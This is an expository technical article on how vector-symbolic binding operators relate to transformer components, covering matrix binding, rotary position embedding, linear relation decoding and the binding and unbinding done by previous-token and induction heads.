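# Which vector-symbolic binding operators can transformer components implement?

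## What is binding, and where does a transformer multiply?

Binding joins two pieces of information, such as a shape and its colour, so that a system can store the pair among other pairs and later recover one part from the other. Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs), also known as hyperdimensional computing, are models that bind by fixed arithmetic on long vectors. The first date from around 1990, shortly after the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lacked the systematic structure of symbolic languages. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, also keep their information in vectors, but training determines their arithmetic. A transformer can use a VSA's binding operator only if one of its components can perform the multiplication the operator requires.

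Adding vectors does not record which features belong to the same object. Suppose a network has one vector each for red, blue, square and circle, and represents a scene as the sum of the vectors for whatever is in it. A red square beside a blue circle gives red + square + blue + circle. A blue square beside a red circle gives the same four terms in another order, and so the same vector. Choosing better vectors would not help, because the two sums are equal whatever the vectors are. Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, uses a red square and a blue circle as the typical example of this binding problem. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, use the older name "superposition catastrophe" and explain that (a + b) + (c + d) equals (a + c) +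 (b + d), so a sum keeps its members but loses their grouping.

VSAs pair a role with a filler. The role is a slot, such as "owner", "second item" or "colour of the square", and the filler is its content. A binding operator takes a role vector r and a filler vector f and returns a vector or table of numbers that represents the pair. Superposition stores several pairs as the sum of their bound vectors. Unbinding takes that sum and one role and returns the role's filler, usually with noise from the other pairs. A cleanup memory, which holds all the known vectors, then replaces the noisy result with the nearest known vector.

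Cleanup relies on random high-dimensional vectors being nearly orthogonal. In 10,000 dimensions, the angle between two random vectors is almost certainly between 85 and 95 degrees (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020, *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*). A sum of such vectors therefore has a large dot product with each of its members and a dot product close to zero with an unrelated vector.

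Storing a single pair requires no multiplication. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, note that one can store the pair (r, f) as r + f and recover f without error by subtracting r. This is an additive code, meaning that no term depends on both parts, and it fails when a second pair is added. Subtracting r₁ from r₁ + f₁ + r₂ + f₂ leaves f₁ + r₂ + f₂, which does not show whether r₁ was paired with f₁ or f₂.

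### The operators

The table lists the main operators for binding a role to a filler, both of length d. The last column describes the result of unbinding when only one pair is stored. If several pairs are summed, the result also contains crosstalk, which is noise from the other pairs.

| Operator | Bound pair | Output size | Unbinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Tᵢⱼ = rᵢfⱼ | d² | rᵀT, exact if r has length one |
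| Elementwise product | (r ⊙ f)ᵢ = rᵢfᵢ | d | Divide by rᵢ; if all rᵢ are ±1, multiply by r again |
| Circular convolution | (r ⊛ f)ₖ = Σᵢ rᵢf₍ₖ₋ᵢ₎, indices wrapping round at d | d | Circular correlation with r, approximate |
| Phasor binding | Product of complex numbers of length one, with angle θₖ + φₖ | d complex numbers | Subtract the role's angles, exact |
| Permutation | Πf, where Π reorders the entries | d | Πᵀ, exact |
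| General matrix binding | Mf, where the matrix M belongs to the role | Number of rows of M | M⁻¹, or Mᵀ if M is orthogonal |

The tensor product is the oldest of these in the VSA literature; Paul Smolensky proposed it for roles and fillers in 1990. Unbinding a sum with r₁ gives Σₖ (r₁·rₖ)fₖ, so if the roles are orthogonal and of length one, the result is f₁ with no crosstalk. But the tensor product takes d² numbers to store, which most later operators were designed to avoid.

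The elementwise product needs the least computation, with d multiplications. Its inverse depends on the entries. Dividing by a bound vector r is exact for a single pair, but in a sum it also divides the other pairs by r, and any entry of r near zero magnifies their noise. *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* avoids this by drawing entries from two bell curves, one centred on each side of zero.

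Circular convolution looks less natural, and its inverse even less so. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, explains the inverse with vectors of three entries. Convolve a role (r₀, r₁, r₂) with a filler (f₀, f₁, f₂), correlate the result with the role, and the first recovered entry is

(r₀² + r₁² + r₂²)f₀ + (r₀r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₂r₀)(f₁ + f₂).

If the role's entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/d, the squares sum to about one and the mixed products average to zero, so unbinding returns f₀ plus noise. By Plate's formulas, the noise variance in each entry is about 1/d, as large as the variance of the filler's own entries. Hiratani and Sompolinsky accordingly find that convolution, with the best scaling, leaves an error of half the filler's variance even when the memory holds one pair. Recognition still works because cleanup compares whole vectors, and the errors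 in hundreds of entries average out.

Phasor binding is circular convolution in the Fourier basis, where convolution becomes an elementwise product of complex numbers. If those numbers all have length one, multiplying them adds their angles, and unbinding subtracts them. If the angles are restricted to 0 and π, phasor binding reduces to the elementwise product of ±1 vectors. A network that stores an angle as its cosine and sine still has to multiply to add two angles, since cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ.

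In permutation and matrix binding, unlike the other operators, the role is a matrix and only the filler is a vector. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) describes encoding a sequence with powers of one permutation: the first item is left unchanged, the second is permuted once, the third twice, and all of them are added. The order of role and filler matters in permutation and matrix binding, but not in the elementwise product or convolution.

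A small example shows the elementwise product at work. Let shapes be the roles and colours the fillers:

square = (1, −1, 1, −1)
red = (1, 1, −1, −1)
square ⊙ red = (1, −1, −1, 1)

The bound vector has a dot product of zero with both square and red, so it resembles neither. Multiplying it by square again gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is red, because each entry of square times itself is one.

Now add a second pair, with circle = (1, 1, −1, 1) and blue = (−1, 1, 1, 1). Their product is (−1, 1, −1, 1), and the two pairs together make (0, 0, −2, 2). To ask for the colour of the square, multiply by square: the result is (0, 0, −2, −2). Its dot product with red is 4 and with blue −4, so cleanup returns red. The scene with the colours exchanged gives (0, 0, 2, −2), and the same question returns blue. Plain addition of the four vectors gives (2, 2, 0, 0) for both scenes. (Four entries suffice only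 because these vectors suit the purpose. Random vectors need hundreds or thousands.)

The distributive law makes this possible. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) lists it among the properties of the elementwise product: c ⊙ (a + b) = c ⊙ a + c ⊙ b. One multiplication therefore unbinds every pair in the sum. The same law can merge objects that should stay separate. Gayler's example is a little star next to a red star. Binding each adjective to "star" gives little ⊙ star + red ⊙ star, which equals (little + red) ⊙ star, the code for one star that is both little and red. To prevent this, he binds each object's properties to another vector that identifies the object.

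### The tensor product as the common parent

An operator B is bilinear if it is linear in each argument separately: B(r, f + g) = B(r, f) + B(r, g), scaling f scales the result, and the same holds for r. Every bilinear operator is a linear compression of the tensor product. To see this, write r as a sum of rᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ has a one in place i and zeros elsewhere, and write f likewise. Linearity lets the sums come out in front:

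B(r, f) = Σᵢⱼ rᵢfⱼ B(eᵢ, eⱼ).

The numbers rᵢfⱼ are the entries of the tensor product. The vectors B(eᵢ, eⱼ) are constants that define the operator and do not depend on r or f. *Graph Embeddings via Tensor Products and Approximately Orthonormal Codes* (Qiu, 2022) proves the general statement, including that the linear map is unique, and derives bilinearity from the requirement that the code for a set of pairs be the sum of the codes for its members. Hiratani and Sompolinsky write the constants as a three-way table Pᵢⱼₖ, so that output k is Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼₖrᵢfⱼ. Setting P to one where i = j = k and to zero elsewhere gives the elementwise product, while setting it to one where i + j equals k modulo d and to zero elsewhere gives circular convolution.

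For square and red, the tensor product has the rows (1, 1, −1, −1), (−1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). Its diagonal is (1, −1, −1, 1), the elementwise product from before. Circular convolution sums the wrapped diagonals that run from top right to bottom left. All four sums are zero here because square varies only at the highest frequency and red has no component at that frequency. Plate requires random entries, which make this kind of cancellation unlikely in long vectors.

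The named operators are a few of the many possible tables P. Hiratani and Sompolinsky searched numerically for the table that best binds one pair without lengthening the vector. They found an operator built from eight-by-eight blocks and related to the octonions (an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers). Its error was one fifth of the filler's variance, compared with one half for convolution. When the sum contained many pairs, a random P did as well as any of the designed operators. There is therefore little reason to expect a trained network that needs some bilinear binding to learn convolution in particular.

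Frady and colleagues consider dense vectors that are each a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The elementwise product of two such vectors is a linear function of the tensor product of their feature coefficients. That tensor product is mostly zeros because each vector uses only a few features. Under suitable conditions, it can therefore be reconstructed from the elementwise product, which has far fewer entries.

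The theorem does not cover the additive code, which is not bilinear because r + (f + g) contains r once, while (r + f) + (r + g) contains it twice. It covers matrix binding only in some cases. Matrix binding is always linear in the filler, but it is linear in the role only if the entries of M are linear functions of a role vector. One VSA operator, vector-derived transformation binding, meets this condition by rearranging the role's entries into a matrix. The version of matrix binding that Schlegel and colleagues tested does not, because it uses a hash of the role vector to decide how to shift the rows and columns of a fixed matrix.

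### The parts of a transformer

A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through learned linear maps and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, identifies this running sum with the superposition of a VSA. This clearly describes the addition correctly, but whether the terms of the sum are bound pairs is an empirical question.

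Attention heads move information between positions. Let x be the vector at the position that receives information and y the vector at a position that might send it. The head computes a query Qx and a key Ky with learned matrices Q and K, and takes their dot product as a matching score:

score(x, y) = (Qx)·(Ky) = xᵀ(QᵀK)y.

This is the query-key form. A softmax turns the scores for all possible senders into positive weights that sum to one. The head then sums OVy over the senders using these weights and adds the result to the receiver. V and O are two more learned matrices, and their product OV is the output-value map. A head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so OV has at most that rank and can carry only that many independent directions out of a residual stream with up to tens of thousands.

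The other half of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. A plain MLP computes Bσ(Ax). It applies a linear map A, then an activation function σ such as ReLU or GELU to each entry (each "neuron"), then a linear map B back to the stream. A gated linear unit (GLU) applies two linear maps to the input, passes one result through σ, and multiplies the two entry by entry, which gives C(σ(Ax) ⊙ Bx) after a final linear map C. SwiGLU is the common version. Removing σ gives a bilinear layer, C(Ax ⊙ Bx).

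### Weights times activations, activations times activations

These formulas use two kinds of multiplication. In Ax or OVy, a weight fixed by training multiplies an activation, which depends on the text. In the query-key score and the GLU, both factors are activations.

Multiplying an activation by a weight matrix can bind a filler to a role if the role is fixed in the weights, because any bilinear operator with a fixed role is a matrix acting on the filler. For example, if a head always reads the previous token, its output-value map could mark whatever it copies as "previous". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe the general scheme, in which Ax + By represents the ordered pair (x, y), and note that it resembles the output of an attention layer. They also list several differences: a transformer has activation functions and layer normalisation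 in between, each head's matrix has low rank, and the matrices of different heads are not guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal or far from the identity. The network has only as many such roles as it has suitable matrices, and it cannot make a new one from a word it has just read.

To bind two vectors, a transformer needs to multiply activations by activations. Attention does this in two limited ways. First, the query-key score multiplies entries of the receiver's vector x by entries of the sender's vector y, but each head reduces all d² products xᵢyⱼ in the tensor product to a single weighted sum. Second, the resulting attention weight multiplies the vector OVy, but it scales every entry by the same amount, so the receiver affects how much of the sender's content arrives but not what that content is.

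Elhage and colleagues found that in small attention-only models, a head that raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay" also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The attention score lets "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the output-value map then raises the probability of both endings, but no term links "in" to "mind".

Several heads together can apply an effective matrix that varies with the input. If each head responds to a different role and has its own output-value map, the attention weights choose among these fixed matrices. This suits a short list of roles, but it does not multiply two arbitrary vectors entry by entry.

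A bilinear layer computes the elementwise product of two linear functions of its input, Ax ⊙ Bx, and a GLU does the same except that it applies an activation function to one of the factors. If A extracts the role from a token's vector x and B extracts the filler, Ax ⊙ Bx is the elementwise product of role and filler. Both must be present at the same position, so an attention head may first have to copy one of them there. The table below compares the operators with the components, where a hidden unit is one entry of Ax ⊙ Bx.

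| Operator | Linear map or output-value map, role fixed in the weights | Bilinear layer or GLU, role and filler both varying |
|---|---|---|
| Additive code | Adds a constant vector | No product needed; the residual stream adds the two |
| Permutation, general matrix | The matrix itself, within the map's rank | Up to d² hidden units, if the matrix is linear in the role vector |
| Elementwise product | Diagonal matrix with r on the diagonal | d hidden units |
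| Circular convolution | Matrix whose columns are shifted copies of r | About 2d hidden units, between a Fourier transform and its inverse |
| Phasor binding | One rotation for each pair of coordinates | Four hidden units for each complex number |
| Tensor product | Matrix with d² rows that writes d scaled copies of f | d² hidden units |

Attention weights can switch between the matrices in the middle column, but this requires one head for each role. As with binding, unbinding a role that the weights fix requires only another matrix, while unbinding a role that comes from the text requires a product of activations.

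Both operands in layer normalisation also come from activations, since it divides a vector by a number computed from that vector. The number is the same for every entry, so the division only rescales the vector and doesn't pair it with another.

The formula for a plain MLP contains no product of activations, but the MLP can approximate one. This works because ab = ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²], and neurons with a nonlinear activation function can approximate a square over a limited range. A plain MLP can therefore replace the bilinear layer anywhere in the right-hand column, with an error that depends on how many neurons it uses for each multiplication.

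## What can a learned linear map bind, and why is it cheap?

Learned linear maps can store an ordered pair (x, y) with a matrix A for the first place and a matrix B for the second:

r = Ax + By,

where r is the stored vector, not a role. Exchanging x and y gives Ay + Bx, which differs from r unless A and B happen to act identically on x − y.

Wattenberg and Viégas found this scheme under several names in linguistics and machine learning. Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, built a whole VSA on it. They give each grammatical role a matrix of random entries and encode "the smart girl saw the gray elephant" as

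M_actor(the + smart + girl) + M_verb(saw) + M_object(the + gray + elephant).

One multiplication binds a whole phrase. "Smart" stays with "girl" because the same matrix multiplies both. The two-matrix form is older. Gallant and Okaywe note that Plate had mentioned it in passing and attributed it to Geoffrey Hinton.

### Reading a pair back

Suppose that x and y are sums of features, which are unit vectors v₁, v₂, … that each represent one property. Let aₖ and bₖ be the strengths of feature k in x and in y. To find out how strongly x contains feature i, take the dot product of r with Avᵢ. If A is orthogonal, it leaves dot products unchanged, and the result is

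r·(Avᵢ) = aᵢ + Σₖ≠ᵢ aₖ(vₖ·vᵢ) + Σₖ bₖ(Bvₖ)·(Avᵢ).

The first term is the answer. The second is noise that x contained before binding, because x's features are only nearly orthogonal. The third is crosstalk from y.

The crosstalk (Bvₖ)·(Avᵢ) is small when A and B are independent random orthogonal matrices. It equals vₖ·(BᵀAvᵢ), and BᵀA sends vᵢ to a random point on the unit sphere. The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed one has mean zero and variance 1/d, so at d = 4,096 its typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016. This also holds when k equals i, so the two copies of a single feature, Avᵢ and Bvᵢ, are as close to perpendicular as two unrelated features.

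Each additional role adds crosstalk. If K roles each hold s features of strength one and the feature directions are random, the dot product contains Ks − 1 unwanted terms, whose sum has a standard deviation of about √((Ks − 1)/d). At width 4,096, ten roles with one feature each give 0.05, compared with a signal of one. A hundred roles with ten features each give 0.49, which makes single readings unreliable.

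Gallant and Okaywe set a stricter test. They add S random vectors with D entries of ±1 and require every member of the sum to have a larger dot product with it than any of N outsiders. The probability of success is about

1 − NS·T(√(D/(2S − 1))),

where T(z) is the chance that a normal variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. For 20 members and 1,000 outsiders, 899 entries give a 98% chance. For 100 members and 100,000 outsiders the figure is 6,927 entries, and for 1,000 members and a million outsiders about 90,000. The required width therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of stored items, but only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary. A system that tolerates some errors needs much less: in simulations of the smallest case, 350 entries put 18 of the 20 members among the 20 closest vectors.

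The random matrices of 2013 were not orthogonal. Gallant (2022) explains in *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures* that one role's matrix may have much larger entries than another's, so that its filler dominates the sum, and that nesting compounds the imbalance. An orthogonal matrix M removes the problem, since ‖Mv‖² = vᵀMᵀMv = ‖v‖². A filler keeps its length under any number of nested roles, so a deeply nested filler counts as much in the sum as one at the top level. Gallant's test case is JSON, a nested format of names, values and lists. Each name gets a matrix, and powers of one further matrix mark places in a list.

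### Why it is easy to learn

One linear layer can hold a permutation or any other binding matrix. Suppose that the layer should turn x into a target t, and that training minimises ½‖Ax − t‖². The gradient for A is

(Ax − t)xᵀ.

This gradient is nonzero whenever the output is wrong and x is not zero, even if A starts at zero. The loss is also convex in A, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

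In a bilinear layer, C(Ax ⊙ Bx), by contrast, the gradient for A is (Cᵀδ ⊙ Bx)xᵀ, where δ is the gradient at the layer's output. A row of A therefore gets no gradient when the corresponding entry of Bx or Cᵀδ is zero. The gradients for B and C depend on the other two projections in the same way.

An attention head falls between these cases. Its output-value map is a product of two learned matrices, and the attention weight on each token multiplies that token's contribution to the gradient. If a head starts by attending evenly to 1,000 tokens, the relevant token's contribution is multiplied by 0.001. The head also has to learn which tokens to attend to, as well as what to copy from them.

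Training does not have to find a permutation or any other particular matrix, because the reading component only has to match whatever matrix the writing component uses. Gallant and Okaywe chose their matrices at random, partly to argue that a brain could bind without precise wiring. A transformer's random initial weights therefore already bind in a weak sense, and much of the remaining work is fitting the reading components to the writing components. The recursive networks of Richard Socher and colleagues, which Gallant and Okaywe point to, are an early example of learned binding matrices. They learned a left and a right matrix by backpropagation and used them to parse sentences and label images.

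Matrix binding takes a lot of computation by VSA standards. A dense matrix of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights and needs as many multiplications, while the elementwise product needs 4,096. Gallant and Okaywe acknowledge that circular convolution, computed with fast Fourier transforms, also takes less computation. But a transformer already multiplies by matrices, so it can implement matrix binding without multiplying activations together, adding hidden neurons or widening the residual stream.

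### Fixed roles and narrow heads

The main limit is that training fixes the set of roles, so a learned linear map can't produce a new matrix for "owner of the green box" when those words appear in a prompt. VSA software can generate matrices for new roles as they arise. *Sutra* (2026), which compiles vector-symbolic programs into tensor operations, hashes each role and uses the hash to generate a random orthogonal matrix for it.

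Nesting lets a few roles mark many positions. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a binary tree in which a parent with child vectors c₁ and c₂ is represented as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂. Because M₁M₂ generally differs from M₂M₁, two matrices give a different code to each of the 2ᵏ leaves at depth k. In a transformer, each level of the tree takes at least one more layer, so the number of layers limits the tree's depth.

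The second limit is rank. In a model of width 4,096 with heads of 128 dimensions, each head's value matrix V keeps at most 128 directions of the sender's vector and erases the other 3,968. A permutation of all 4,096 entries has rank 4,096. Heads add their outputs, so h heads that attend to the same token with the same weights can reach a combined rank of 128h. A full permutation therefore needs 32 heads, which is every head in the layer in the standard design. Many recent models let several heads share a value matrix. If four heads share each one, the layer passes on at most 1,024 directions, and no single layer can permute the full vector.

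A head rarely needs to copy everything, though. With D = 128 and 100,000 outsiders, Gallant and Okaywe's formula gives a probability near 1 for a sum of two random vectors and about 94% for a sum of three, if nothing else in the stream interferes. So 128 directions are ample for the identity of one token, but not for the dozens of features that may have accumulated in its vector by the middle layers.

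Wattenberg and Viégas note that a feature vᵢ can still be read back when A is low-rank, if Avᵢ is about as long as vᵢ. This depends on which directions the head keeps. A random choice of 128 directions out of 4,096 would preserve only 1/32 of a typical feature's squared length. Training therefore has to align each head with the features it should copy, and in a nested code it also has to align the second head with the first head's output.

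### Rotary position embedding

Token position is one kind of role for which a transformer does get a new matrix whenever one is needed. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding, which rotates vectors by an angle proportional to position. According to *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026), it is now a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

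The method splits a head's query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair at its own speed. In the usual setting, which Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, set out in detail, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Let R be the matrix that performs one token's worth of rotation on all pairs. The head multiplies the query at position m by Rᵐ and the key at position n by Rⁿ. Since R is orthogonal, the transpose of Rᵐ is R⁻ᵐ, and the score is

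(RᵐQx)·(RⁿKy) = (Qx)ᵀR⁻ᵐRⁿKy = (Qx)ᵀRⁿ⁻ᵐKy.

The score depends on the positions m and n only through their difference. Two tokens get the same score at positions 5 and 8 as at 1,005 and 1,008 if their vectors x and y stay the same.

In VSA terms, position n is the role, Rⁿ is its matrix and the key is the filler. This is phasor binding with angles proportional to position, and it has the same structure as the sequence code that uses powers of one permutation. Dhayalkar lists rotary embedding as the transformer's counterpart to the permutations and rotations of VSAs, but the comparison fits only the keys. Rotary embedding rotates queries and keys but not values, so the content that the head adds to the residual stream carries no rotation to mark where it came from. It helps decide which token a head reads, but it does not store a bound pair of token and position for later layers to unbind.

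A head can use the rotation to attend to the token a fixed distance away. If every key equals k and every query equals R⁻¹k, the score is kᵀRⁿ⁻ᵐ⁺¹k, which is largest at the previous token, n = m − 1. A coordinate pair that turns by one radian per token contributes its full squared length to the score there, but only cos 1 ≈ 0.54 of it at the positions on either side. Barbero and colleagues found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that come close to this construction, and proved that attention without a positional encoding cannot produce such heads.

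However, most of the length of Gemma's queries and keys lies in the slowest-rotating pairs. Barbero and colleagues suspect that these pairs match content, which slow rotation disturbs least. But even slow rotation adds up over a long text, and performance improved when they trained two-billion-parameter models without rotating the slowest pairs. Binding to position evidently helps heads that attend by position but interferes with those that attend by meaning.

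### Echo features

Matrix binding would also affect how researchers interpret a model. Many use dictionary learning, usually with a sparse autoencoder, to find feature directions such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few of them. Wattenberg and Viégas consider activations of the form x + Ay, where x and y draw on the same m features. Dictionary learning will probably return 2m directions, v₁ to vₘ and Av₁ to Avₘ, so each concept appears twice, once for each place in the pair. They call the duplicates "echo" features. A list of three would produce three versions of every concept, and a tree could produce more.

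Echoes could mislead attempts to steer a model. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, v is the direction for toxic content, and a layer multiplies the previous token's vector by a matrix A and adds the result to the current token's vector. If a researcher trains a probe on the last token of many prompts, and that token is always a harmless function word, the probe will find the echo Av, because the toxicity comes from the previous word. Subtracting Av from every token may do little, because later layers may respond more strongly to v, which represents the toxicity of the current word. The best direction for detecting a property would then differ from the best one for changing it, as several groups have reported for real models.

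The argument assumes that A is far from the identity. If a head copies features almost unchanged, the echo coincides with the original. A low-rank head can echo only the features it passes on. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks have many echoes, but they propose looking for a single linear map that pairs up many redundant features. Such a map would also reveal the binding matrix.

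### Linear relation decoding

The best-known evidence for role-specific matrices in language models comes from work on factual relations. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a relation such as "plays the instrument" acts as one matrix W and one constant vector b, so that if s is the model's internal vector for Miles Davis, Ws + b gives the model's output. They computed W without training, by averaging the derivative of the model's output with respect to s over eight examples and scaling it up by a constant.

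Hernandez and colleagues scored each map by its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which it predicts the same first token as the full model. In the model GPT-J, the maps for almost half of 47 relations scored above 60%. But for "company CEO" no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly. They also inverted W to compute a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar", and such edits often succeeded.

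A successful linear readout W is weak evidence that W is an unbinding matrix. If the subject's vector contained its instrument as Mo, where o is the object and M is an orthogonal matrix for the relation, then Mᵀ would recover o, and W would resemble Mᵀ. But any bilinear operator becomes a matrix once its role is fixed, and the readout would work even without binding if the model had one direction for "trumpeter" and another for "guitarist".

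Later work makes separate role matrices less likely. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps worked on relations they did not come from, in several cases with a faithfulness above 0.7. For example, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both extract the general property "country of X". Christ and colleagues also trained a compact tensor network to generate all 47 maps from fewer than a million parameters, compared with 788 million for separate matrices. Independent random role matrices would have nothing in common, so they would not work on each other's relations or compress this way. The network was more accurate than the derivative-based maps, but its accuracy was still modest, averaging 0.42 on unseen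 subjects from a larger set of relations, against 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer.

The result also depends on the model and the method. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained linear probes to reproduce a model's whole distribution over the possible answers, and found linear structure that the derivative method misses. For the tense of a sentence, the probe matched Llama-3.1-8B almost exactly (a divergence of 0.02) but Gemma-2-2B much less well (0.23). The fit also varied with the layer and the wording of the question.

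Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, offer an explanation for the large differences between relations. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the derivative method reached 87.5% for a country's capital but 7.5% for a person's father. They built a second readout from the neutral prompt "X is known for", which gave it no information about the relation, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to each factual question. Across 28 relations, this rank predicted faithfulness with a correlation of 0.74, and the association held in all seven models they tested. How well a relation can be decoded linearly thus depends largely on how prominent earlier layers have already made the answer in the subject's vector, regardless of the relation's own matrix.

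Some high scores are also easy to get. For the university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well without identifying the university. Father, mother and company CEO fell furthest below the prediction. In these relations, nearly every subject has a different answer, and there are hundreds of possible answers.

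## How do previous-token and induction heads bind and unbind?

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in two-layer transformers without MLPs. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Together, the two heads bind, unbind and copy, and researchers can check each step in the weights of small models.

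### The two-head circuit

Take the text "When Ann Lee met Bob Ray, Ann", treat each word as one token, and write ann, lee and so on for the tokens' vectors. Let Q₁, K₁, V₁ and O₁ be the matrices of the previous-token head, and Q₂, K₂, V₂ and O₂ those of the induction head. The previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, multiplies that token's vector by M = O₁V₁ and adds the result to the stream:

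| Position | Contents after the previous-token head |
|---|---|
| Ann | ann + M when |
| Lee | lee + M ann |
| met | met + M lee |
| Bob | bob + M met |
| Ray | ray + M bob |

This is the binding step, which uses the code r = Ax + By, where A is the identity and B is M. The matrix M represents the role "previous token", and the filler is the preceding token.

At the second "Ann", the induction head computes a query from ann and compares it with the key at every earlier position. If u is the vector of the token before a given position, the score there contains the term

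(Q₂ ann)·(K₂M u) = annᵀ(Q₂ᵀK₂M)u.

If Q₂ᵀK₂M acts on token vectors like λI, a positive multiple of the identity, the term is λ(ann·u). This is large at "Lee", where u is ann, and close to zero elsewhere, so the softmax gives "Lee" most of the weight.

The matrix Q₂ᵀK₂ does the unbinding. If M is orthogonal, a VSA would multiply the vector at "Lee" by Mᵀ, which gives ann plus the noise Mᵀlee, and compare the result with known vectors. The head does the same if Q₂ᵀK₂ equals λMᵀ, except that it computes only the dot product with ann, so the unbound vector never appears in the residual stream.

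The output-value map O₂V₂ then copies lee from the chosen position, adding it to the stream at the second "Ann" in a form that raises the probability of "Lee". This requires V₂ to pass on lee and suppress M ann, while K₂ has to do the opposite. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) counts this routing as a separate step, alongside attending to the previous token, copying it, matching, and copying the answer.

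The transformer leaves each bound pair, such as ann and lee, at its own position, whereas a VSA would typically add all the pairs together in one vector. The transformer unbinds only to find the right position, and lee needs no unbinding because M never acted on it there. Each vector holds only two tokens, which keeps crosstalk low, but the model has to keep keys and values for every position.

### Evidence from the weights

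Elhage and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer model. To measure how strongly Q₂ᵀK₂ reads what O₁V₁ writes, they compared the size of the two matrices' product with the sizes of the factors. The product was larger than chance for a previous-token head in the first layer and the induction heads in the second. They then calculated how strongly each vocabulary token matches every token, including itself, through Q₂ᵀK₂M, and how much it raises the probability of every token through O₂V₂. Mostly positive eigenvalues in these two tables indicate that tokens tend to match and copy themselves, and the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. Eigenvalues describe only the average, so a matrix with positive ones can still lower the probability of some tokens it should copy. But the heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together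 doesn't help.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters through training. Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads during a short period early in training, when its use of earlier text to predict later text also improved sharply. One-layer models went through the same change only when Olsson and colleagues altered their keys so that a single layer could form induction heads. This supports the view that, in ordinary induction circuits, the first head brings the previous token into the key. The evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones, where the researchers defined induction heads by behaviour because they could not yet reverse-engineer the circuit through the MLPs.

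They also saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token. An earlier head attends from the second "Ann" to the first and copies the first token's position vector p into the stream, giving ann + M′p. The induction head's query rotates p forward by one position and matches the token there. This is still matrix binding, but the filler is now a position and the bound pair is on the query side. Models that use only rotary position embedding have no position vectors in the stream to copy. GPT-2 also has the original circuit. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines the connection from a previous-token head in layer 4 to the keys of an induction head in layer 5.

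### What later work changed

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, mapped every matrix in a small model with two layers of one head each, trained to label an item after reading a list of items and labels. The residual stream used only four subspaces, one each for the original embeddings (t), O₁V₁t, O₂V₂t and O₂V₂O₁V₁t. One simple pattern dominated the weights in each layer, with the first layer matching adjacent positions and the second matching a token with the one the first head had retrieved.

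They then simplified the architecture so that each head wrote its output into new coordinates instead of adding it to the old ones. They proved that, with idealised data and weights that start at zero, training can change only 19 numbers, however large the model. Only three became large: how strongly a label attends to the item before it, how strongly the query matches that retrieved item, and how strongly the last layer outputs the label. Training these three alone worked as well as training all 19. But the new coordinates already give the model separate subspaces, so this result describes how a transformer learns when to bind and match, not how it learns M.

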